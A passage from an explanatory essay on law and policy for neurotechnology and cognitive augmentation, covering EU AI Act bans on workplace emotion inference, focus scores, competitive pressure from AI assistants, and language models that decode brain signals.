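The EU AI Act applies to the webcam program only if the program counts as AI. Elizalde Carranza explains in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* that the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, without learning, reasoning or modelling. A typing tracker that deducted a point for every pause over ten seconds might be excluded for this reason. A program that estimates gaze from video would almost certainly count as AI, because it depends on machine learning.

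The Act bans companies from using AI that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to a choice that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The recitals in the Act's preamble allow for lawful medical treatment and for ordinary advertising that complies with the law.

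An employer who openly ranks staff by focus score is not manipulating them in this sense, but the ban could apply if the software secretly used signs of exhaustion to time messages that kept a worker at her desk until she became ill.

The more relevant ban prohibits AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Horiuchi explains that the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, so it doesn't cover software that judges a worker's mood from the content of her emails. Webcam images of her face should count as biometric data. Her typing rhythm probably does too, because the Act's definition includes behavioural characteristics.

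It is less clear whether attention counts as an emotion. The recitals list happiness, anger and excitement as examples of emotions and exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a haulage company may use a camera to detect tired drivers without needing the safety exception. Attention doesn't fit neatly into either group. Psychologists usually treat it as a cognitive process, which favours an employer who wants to monitor it. But the list of emotions is not exhaustive, and the Commission's guidelines give a school that uses emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as an example of banned practice.

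Those guidelines do not bind the courts, and a company could argue that its software detects gaze, not emotion. A score that includes boredom or enthusiasm probably falls under the ban, while one based only on gaze and pauses may well fall outside it. The safety exception might cover a focus score for crane operators, but a company would find it hard to justify one for office staff on safety grounds.

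Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks either one can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the focus score falls outside the emotion ban, it will probably be "high-risk", a category that includes AI for monitoring workers' performance or deciding on promotions. High-risk systems must meet several requirements, including ones on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. But an amendment published in July 2026 postponed these requirements for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027.

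For now, an employer whose score is outside the ban has to comply mainly with general data protection law. That law treats both scores as personal data and calculating them as profiling, but it protects them more strictly only if they reveal something on a fixed list, such as the worker's health. It also gives the worker safeguards against important decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. Under official guidance, the company cannot avoid these safeguards by having a manager approve every result without real review.

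Elizalde Carranza concludes that the AI Act may reduce many of neurotechnology's risks and that new neurorights may be unnecessary. That is plausible for the risks of manipulation and intrusive inference. But the study explicitly excludes unequal access and a possible race for enhancement, so its conclusion does not cover competitive pressure.

### Starting from the inference

Horiuchi's entry test applies when somebody treats a technology's output as evidence about an identifiable person's mind, so it would cover both focus scores. Renaming the score "engagement" would not exempt it if managers still used it to judge concentration.

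The answers to seven yes-or-no questions then determine how strict the rules are. One question is the entry test, and the others cover topics such as secrecy, the importance of the decision, the consequences of refusing and the risk of serious errors that are hard to reverse. The table applies the questions to the webcam program.

| Use of the webcam program | Result | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
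| A worker measures her own focus, and the data stay on her laptop | Tier 1 | Plain information about what the score means and how uncertain it is |
| An employer monitors focus continuously, with no penalty for refusing and no major decision | Tier 2 | Evidence of validity, renewable permission and a way to pause |
| An employer uses focus scores for promotions | Tier 3 | Validation for this use, independent review and a way to contest the score |
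| An employer secretly infers depression and dismisses the worker | Presumptively banned | No use without a narrow, independently authorised exception |

Employers could therefore still legally use focus scores to decide promotions if they disclosed the practice. The presumptive ban applies only to a "core attribute", such as mental health, religious commitment or intention, and momentary attention probably does not qualify. The employer would still have to let a human reviewer depart from the score and, where feasible, offer an equivalent route to promotion that did not use it. A works council, regulator or similar body could look for patterns across the workforce.

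This scheme still gives the brain some special status, since a company that derived the score from an implant would have additional duties concerning bodily safety and removal. Horiuchi describes the tiers as provisional legal design, so nobody yet knows whether they would reduce errors or abuse.

### Regulating the use or the infrastructure

José M. Muñoz, who supported Girardi's side in the Emotiv case, would regulate neurodata according to how people use it. In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), he argues that this approach can protect both basic researchers and the people whose data they use, without halting research. Researchers have a practical interest in this because US states define neurodata differently, which makes recordings harder to collect and share.

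A rule of this kind would forbid or set conditions on a specific use, such as basing promotions on inferred concentration. It could apply whether the data came from a webcam or a headband. It would not cover a laboratory that recorded the same signals but made no decisions about its volunteers. SB 947 already takes this approach to discipline and dismissal.

Horiuchi considers use-based regulation the most serious alternative to his proposal, and would prefer it wherever legislators can define the harmful act directly. But a score can circulate before anyone uses it to make a decision. One company may calculate it and another may buy it, and by the time an employer relies on it, nobody may know how the first company tested it. His scheme would require a record of the conditions that produced the score, and would let the worker challenge the score before an employer used it. This is an advantage,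 but it requires much more paperwork.

The European Group on Ethics starts with the systems that make such products possible. Its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, calls these systems "neuro-AI infrastructures" and includes devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices among them. According to ERA Portal Austria, the group recommends stronger protection for neurodata and for inferences from them, public-interest bodies able to govern the infrastructure, and a review of whether existing EU law is adequate. It also wants to protect people from disproportionate control where organisations use such inferences for consequential purposes.

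A company could record volunteers with an EEG headband and a webcam at the same time, train a model to predict the EEG focus score from the video, and sell the webcam software to employers without the headband. The employees would never provide neural data, so a law that protects only neural data would not cover them, even though the software depends on other people's brain recordings. A regulator who supervised the whole chain, from recording to use, could set conditions when the company trained the model.

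The recommendations cover neurodata and inferences from them, so they appear not to cover a focus score developed entirely from faces and typing, without brain recordings. They are also advice to the European Commission and do not bind employers or software companies.

### Would "mental data" include almost everything?

The main objection to source-neutral rules is that nearly everything a person does reveals something about her mind. Typing speed may show tiredness, and purchases may show anxiety. If a law protected all such information as "mental data", a shop might need special consent to keep a list of orders, and regulators would have little time left for serious cases.

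In response, Horiuchi proposes regulating inferences about mental states, not the data used to make them. His test covers a spelling assistant only if someone uses its correction history to build, for example, a depression profile. It covers a heart-rate reading only if software presents it as anxiety. It excludes judgments people make without technology and recommendations based only on a customer's purchases.

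This reply is largely convincing, but the boundary depends on how people treat the output, which can be hard to prove. An employer might rank staff by minutes of keyboard activity and insist that the ranking measures work, not attention. Applying the test would then depend on evidence such as emails, training material or how managers discussed the figures.

A related objection is that a law on mental-state inference could give weak science official approval. If a statute regulates focus scores, managers may assume that they measure focus. Horiuchi accepts this danger but answers that regulating a score would not make it valid or acceptable as evidence. The employer would have to justify the score or stop using it.

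### When concentration becomes a ranking

In the earlier example of two workers competing for a promotion, the employer saw only the finished work. A focus score also lets managers see workers' mental effort and compare everyone on one scale. The following calculation is an illustration.

The promotion is again worth 100, and the device is a stimulator that costs its user 20 and improves concentration only slightly. Many other things affect the quality of the finished work, so the device raises a worker's chance of promotion only from 50% to 55%. That is worth 5, so neither worker buys it. If the employer decides by focus score instead, the same improvement raises the chance to 75%, because it affects the score much more directly. That is worth 25, so each worker gains 5 by buying the device. The employer's switch to focus scores therefore leads both workers to buy it, and, as before, each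 ends with 30 instead of 50.

Some workers would find cheaper ways to raise their scores, such as keeping their eyes on the screen, and would then be competing to look attentive. A worker who privately tracked her own concentration, however, might discover that her expensive headband did nothing and stop using it.

Employers are interested in this kind of measurement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns in *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, that affordable technology has made the surveillance of workers much more intrusive. Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that a growing number of companies try to monitor or predict workers' emotional states. He quotes Annette Bernhardt, an adviser at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, as saying there are "literally no rules of the road" for electronic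 monitoring.

If the law banned the use of focus scores at work, workers would again compete on their finished work, which the device does not improve enough to justify its price. AB 1883 and the EU's emotion ban would have this effect if they covered attention. Unlike ordinary privacy rules, they could then reduce competitive pressure without restricting stimulators. But they would remove only the pressure that measurement had added, and a device that greatly improved the work would still be worth buying.

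Rules that allow the score but improve its quality may have the opposite effect. Horiuchi's third tier and the AI Act's high-risk requirements would make scores more accurate, which would protect workers from unfair mistakes. But employers would then have better reason to rely on the scores, and workers would have more to gain from raising theirs. An alternative route would not fully solve this, because workers with good scores would still choose to share them.

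The bans have a similar weakness. They restrict the employer's tools but do not clearly prevent a worker from measuring her concentration with her own webcam and mentioning the result at her appraisal.

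## AI assistants as augmentation without a brain device

More than a billion people now use AI, and most of them need only a phone or a laptop. A general-purpose assistant drafts text, writes code and answers questions, so it can raise a person's mental output without a sensor on their head. This makes it the hardest case for neurorights. For example, an analyst at an insurance company might write her reports with a chatbot. Nobody told her to, but her colleagues use one and finish their reports faster than she did when she wrote alone.

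### What assistants add to a person's work

The most detailed evidence comes from software, because programming tools record who used AI and when. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

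The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 in April 2026. Part of this rise occurred among all developers at once, whether or not they used the tools, so AI may not explain all of it. To account for this, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. They estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. Output hardly changed when the order came, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, although productive developers may simply use AI more.

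The new pull requests were larger than the old ones, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. But there was more code to check, and the load on each reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 89% of pull requests before the order but only 68% by the end, while automated reviewers took over much of the work.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools increased saved code changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and software releases by only 30%. They attribute the difference to the human steps between writing code and releasing it.

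A manager who counts code changes will see the AI user as nearly three times as productive as before, although she releases only 30% more software. Her colleagues then have to match the larger figure, so they face more competitive pressure than the real benefit would create.

Three of the four app marketplaces in the study also had more new apps, but total use of new apps did not grow in any of them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people haven't discovered them yet. If the audience is fixed, app developers are in much the same position as the two workers competing for one promotion, because each has to work faster to keep the same share.

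Outside software, most of the evidence about AI's effect on productivity is opinion. In May 2026, 65% of employees whose organisations had introduced AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity. British workers seem less impressed. TechFinitive's *Workers don't like AI* reports that in a King's College London survey, 47% of workers thought AI made no real difference to how well they did their job, while 86% of employers claimed at least modest gains. Employers who have paid for the tools have some incentive to see gains. Still, the gains measured in software are far more substantial than any found in trials of consumer headbands.

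It is less clear whether assistants weaken their users' own abilities. The Decoder describes a case study in which medical students who relied on AI alone, without human feedback, performed worst but felt most confident. Weaker students may have relied on AI more to begin with, so the case study does not prove that AI caused the difference. The overconfidence is still worrying, because people who don't notice a skill fading have no reason to practise it. Losing skill would also make the pressure harder for the analyst to escape, because after a few years she might write worse reports without the chatbot than she did before she started using it.

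### Who puts pressure on users?

Few workers are explicitly required to use AI. In Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,078 US workers, 6% said they had to use it. That may be an overestimate, because 38% of the sample used AI daily, compared with 15% in the Gallup poll reported in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

Employers can also pressure workers to use AI without issuing a general order. He and colleagues mention that the online shopping company Shopify calls effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives them no credit for saving time.

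A strict requirement to use an AI assistant can produce the appearance of augmentation without actual augmentation. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company where only 14.8% of employees had tried the new AI assistant after a month. The company then ordered about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who repeatedly fell short had to pay 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. Many people tried the assistant for the first time, but 12% of users stopped at exactly 200 queries, and 31% of all queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

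Three months later, headquarters halved the target. Some branches told their staff at once, while others waited or kept the old target for the rest of the year, so the researchers could compare them. The lower target cut queries by 30%, and about nine-tenths of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, so at this company easing the pressure helped the employer as well as the staff. The branches did not switch at random, but their sales had followed similar trends beforehand.

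Pressure from other workers is probably more common than direct orders. *Many workers would remove generative AI, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 2,500 knowledge workers in five countries by the technology company Adaptavist. In the survey, 23% used AI to keep pace with colleagues and 25% to meet workload demands, while 42% spent more time checking AI-generated material than the tools saved them. If some of these workers keep using AI only because refusing would put them behind, they face the same competitive pressure as the two workers. Still, 67% of respondents wanted their organisation to use more AI.

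Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of a US technology company with about 200 workers, in which AI raised output but did not reduce workloads. If employers come to expect the higher output, workers face the pressure and perhaps burnout, while the company keeps most of the benefit.

Students compete for grades, and some say this is why they use AI. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *New HEPI and Kortext Report*, found that 95% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates used AI, and 94% used it to support assessed work. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that students at a liberal arts college most often used AI to save time, but some adopted it because of their classmates. One had noticed that users "are getting better grades than me". In *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student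 Learning* (2026), another student said it was discouraging to get lower grades without AI than a classmate got with it.

A survey by the higher education site Wonkhe (2026) suggests that poorer students worry less than others about falling behind if they don't use AI. Among students who did not qualify for means-tested funding, 62% thought that not using AI put them, or would put them, at a competitive disadvantage, compared with 45% of those who did qualify. Students who qualified were also nine percentage points less likely to use AI in assessed work. Perhaps students feel the pressure most when the people around them already use AI.

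King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people in a UK study deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. Better privacy law would remove one of their reasons for holding back, as it would with brain devices.

### When the AI itself is the rival

AI can also do whole tasks itself. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests labeled "AI-authored" rose from almost nothing to about 90%. In Adaptavist's survey, half of the workers said their performance was now compared with AI-generated work.

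In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a survey of 506 senior decision-makers in UK businesses, 54% said AI was mainly assisting their workers and 15% said it was mainly replacing them. The share who expected it to be mainly replacing them in five years' time was 23%. But around a fifth had already reduced hiring or cut jobs because of AI, according to HRreview's *Public fears AI job losses as entry-level roles come under pressure*. Many also felt growing pressure from investors, shareholders and senior managers to adopt AI faster.

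An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from competition between colleagues. Suppose the analyst costs her employer 6,000 a month and writes 10 reports, or 600 per report. With a chatbot she writes 15, or 400 per report. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) can produce an equally good report for 450, including the cost of a person checking it. Without the chatbot she is more expensive than the agent, so she needs the chatbot to keep her job even if none of her colleagues uses one. If the agent's cost falls to 300 per report, she has to write 20 reports a month to match it.

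The two workers competing for a promotion would both be better off if they agreed not to use the device. A similar agreement among analysts would backfire, because each of them would cost 600 per report again and the employer could buy the agent instead. A law that limited only what workers may use would have the same result. A rule to relieve this pressure would have to cover the employer's use of the agent or support people who lose work to it.

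Human checking still limits how much AI can replace, but this may not protect many jobs. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to first make teams smaller and then move resources to the later stages of production.

This competition could also increase demand for brain devices. Erler and Müller suggest that people whose jobs AI threatens might respond by using brain-computer interfaces to integrate more closely with it.

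### Does any neurorights law cover the analyst?

Each neurorights law applies only if its trigger is met. The table shows whether the analyst's use of her chatbot meets these triggers, or those of the related European and Californian rules. She types questions and the chatbot drafts text, but it does not estimate her mood or attention.

| Instrument | Trigger | Does the analyst's chatbot meet it? |
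|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Brain activity and information from it | No, only the general principle that technology should serve people applies |
| Chile's pending bill | A device connected to the central nervous system | No |
| US state neural data laws | Data from measuring the nervous system | No |
| UNESCO's clause on pressure | Neurotechnology used for enhancement | No |
| UNESCO's data provisions | Data that could be used to infer a mental state | Probably not, if it uses her words only to draft reports |
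| EU rules on brain stimulators | Current or magnetic fields sent through the skull | No |
| Proposed moratorium | A non-medical implant | No |
| EU ban on emotion inference at work | AI that infers emotions from biometric data | No |
| California's AB 1883 | Workplace surveillance that collects neural data or recognises emotional states | No |

These answers would be the same even if the analyst's employer ordered her to use the chatbot and fined her for refusing, because UNESCO's clause on pressure and the pending Illinois bill cover only neurotechnology.

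### Is an assistant "indirect neurotechnology"?

One proposed solution is to widen the definition of neurotechnology. Saracini (2026), in *Cognitive sovereignty and neuro-justice*, argues that AI can act as "indirect neurotechnology" because personalised systems influence attention, emotion and decisions in ways that resemble some effects of direct brain stimulation. Unlike books and films, these systems adapt to each person's reactions. Saracini argues that if augmentation means altering cognitive states to improve performance, AI that does this through a screen also raises the concerns behind neurorights. She proposes a right to "cognitive sovereignty", which would let people control their own cognitive processes and resist any technology that changes their perspective and agency without their conscious consent.

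The argument has some force, since a law meant to protect the mind has no obvious reason to ignore a harm just because it arrives through the eyes. But Saracini's main concern is manipulation. The analyst knows that she is using a chatbot and has chosen to, so the proposed right would protect her if the chatbot secretly steered her conclusions, but not against colleagues who use chatbots well.

The wider definition would change little under the US state laws, because calling the chatbot neurotechnology would not turn the analyst's typed questions into measurements of her nervous system. Under Chile's bill, the Public Health Institute would have to register every assistant as safe and effective before anyone used it, and developers change their models frequently. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, states should then prohibit employers from pressing staff to use assistants for augmentation, and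 workers' representatives would have a say before an employer introduced them.

Opponents can say that such a wide category would make neurorights meaningless, the same objection that a broad category of "mental data" faces. Social media feeds, language-learning apps and many video games also adapt to their users. If all of them needed the written consent that Chile's bill requires for brain devices, people would soon sign the forms without reading them.

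Saracini's definition is narrower than the objection implies, since it requires large-scale personalisation, which an ordinary television programme would not have. It still covers a large share of consumer software. A better objection to her proposal is that legislators can get its main benefit without it. They could copy UNESCO's clause on pressure into employment law and apply it to any augmenting tool, and nobody would have to decide whether a chatbot is neurotechnology.

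### Is an assistant part of its user's mind?

Erler and Müller mention the extended mind thesis as a possible challenge to the usual view that a calculator is only a tool. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced the thesis in 1998 with the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down addresses in a notebook. They concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always carries it, finds what he needs in it easily and trusts it automatically, much as other people trust their memory.

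Like Otto's notebook, the analyst's chatbot is easy to reach. But a careful analyst trusts it less and checks what it writes, because it can make mistakes that sound confident. Otto also wrote his notebook himself, whereas the chatbot can change overnight when its developer updates it. Someone who has stored years of notes in an assistant and retrieves them without a second thought would have a better claim that the assistant is part of their mind.

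If the law accepted the extended mind argument, an employer who searched the analyst's chat history would be intruding on her mental privacy, and one who closed her account might be interfering with her mental integrity. She would also have a stronger case for fair access. But these protections help people who want to use an assistant, while the analyst needs a way to refuse one without falling behind. The argument would also make it harder to justify restrictions that could ease competitive pressure, because a school that banned chatbots would be restricting part of its pupils' minds.

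### Rules for schools and workplaces

The alternative is to regulate the use of AI assistants in places where people compete, and schools have been the first to do so. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced limits on students' use of generative AI. Education Week reported that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while the Los Angeles moratorium covers all students.

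Like UNESCO's limit for healthy children, these rules address competitive pressure directly, because they also apply to a pupil's classmates. They are too new for anyone to know how they affect learning or that pressure. Homework is a weakness, since a pupil can use a chatbot at home and her teacher may not notice. Families that ignore the rules would then gain an advantage over families that follow them.

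Examinations are easier to protect because a chatbot's direct help, unlike the effects of past brain stimulation, ends when the student can no longer open it. Universities could relieve much of the pressure by moving marks from coursework to supervised examinations, though they would lose what long essays and projects teach. Clearer rules would also help. In Wonkhe's survey, only 38% of the students eligible for means-tested funding, and 28% of the others, found the line between acceptable and unacceptable AI use "completely clear".

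A union can negotiate limits that no single worker could obtain. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with film and television companies, a company could not require a writer to use AI software, and a writer could use it only with the company's consent. Companies had to disclose when material they gave writers was AI-generated. They also could not use AI-generated material to reduce a writer's credit, which gave writers some protection from competition with AI. The agreement's effect on competitive pressure is hard to measure because writers can use chatbots secretly.

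Employment law could extend the ban on compulsory use to everyone. This would help the few workers who are ordered to use AI, and the Chinese company's experience suggests that some employers would lose little by relaxing their demands. A rule that also stopped employers from grading workers on their AI use would go further. Neither rule would protect the analyst, whose employer asks only for good reports. An opt-out wouldn't protect her either. Kate Devlin of King's College London wants people to be able to choose when AI is used and to opt out where it matters, but the analyst can already stop using her chatbot and would still face the consequences for her career.

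Erler and Müller suggest an optional certification process for AI advisers, similar to the one for human advisers, and report that Norway's financial sector has begun to do this. Certification, like published tests of brain devices, would ease the pressure on the analyst only when a product proved poor.

Competition law has a smaller role. It can improve access by stopping a dominant supplier from overcharging for an assistant or shutting out rivals. But cheaper assistants would also bring more people into the race to augment themselves, as a subsidy would.

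Labour and education rules still address the pressure to use AI assistants better than a wider definition of neurotechnology would, because they can specify the conduct that creates the pressure and who is responsible for it. They work best where someone organises the competition, such as a school, an examiner or an employer who grades staff on their AI use. Neither approach helps much where customers or managers simply prefer the better result.

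### Language models that interpret brain signals

Assistants and brain devices may not stay separate. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) describe NeuroLM, a model that converts EEG signals into tokens, the small units in which a language model processes text. Its developers have adapted it to six tasks, including recognising emotions and predicting mental workload. Two consumer sleep headbands already read EEG and respond with sound in real time. But no current system can read arbitrary thoughts, and wellness headsets give only rough estimates of states such as focus. Muscle movements easily distort these estimates.

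*Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov, 2026) explains how a fuller combination might work. A brain-computer interface first reduces brain activity to a simple pattern. A language model then combines the pattern with other information, such as the user's earlier messages, guesses what she means, and turns the guess into speech, a summary for a doctor or an adjustment to a lesson. A pattern linked to frustration could mean that she needs help, wants a different task or feels physical discomfort. The risk is that the model produces a fluent sentence she didn't mean, and only she can confirm whether it is right.

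Suppose the analyst's chatbot now comes with an EEG headband and gives simpler explanations when her mental workload rises. Her work may hardly change, but new rules would apply. Chile's constitution would protect information from her brain activity, California's privacy act would treat it as sensitive, and UNESCO's clause on pressure would apply if her employer ordered her to wear the headband. As with focus scores, the supplier could avoid most of these rules by estimating her workload from her typing instead.

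Bhattacharjee and colleagues would give such systems duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, like those of a doctor or lawyer. They want developers to build these duties into the technology, partly through a "guardian model", and legislators to make them enforceable. A loyal assistant could not pass the analyst's workload score to her manager against her interests or steer her towards a sponsor's product. It would still help her outperform her colleagues if she asked, so the duties would protect her from the supplier but would not reduce competition among colleagues.

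Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov also predict a "neuro-linguistic divide", in which people with better access to these systems would get better augmentation, communication and medical diagnosis. They give no data for this forecast, but the reasoning is plausible, because a person would need both a good device and a model that works well in her language and culture. Saracini adds that developers calibrate most neurotechnology on people from rich Western countries, who make up a small part of humanity. A free headset might therefore work badly for someone whose brain and circumstances differ from theirs, and a subsidy alone would not close the divide.

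Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov propose certifying language models for bias and legally recognizing the conclusions that models draw from neural signals. Saracini would first ask who needs the technology most, and would put clinical needs before augmentation. A patient who cannot speak would then get publicly funded access before the analyst, though the analyst's colleagues could still buy the system themselves.
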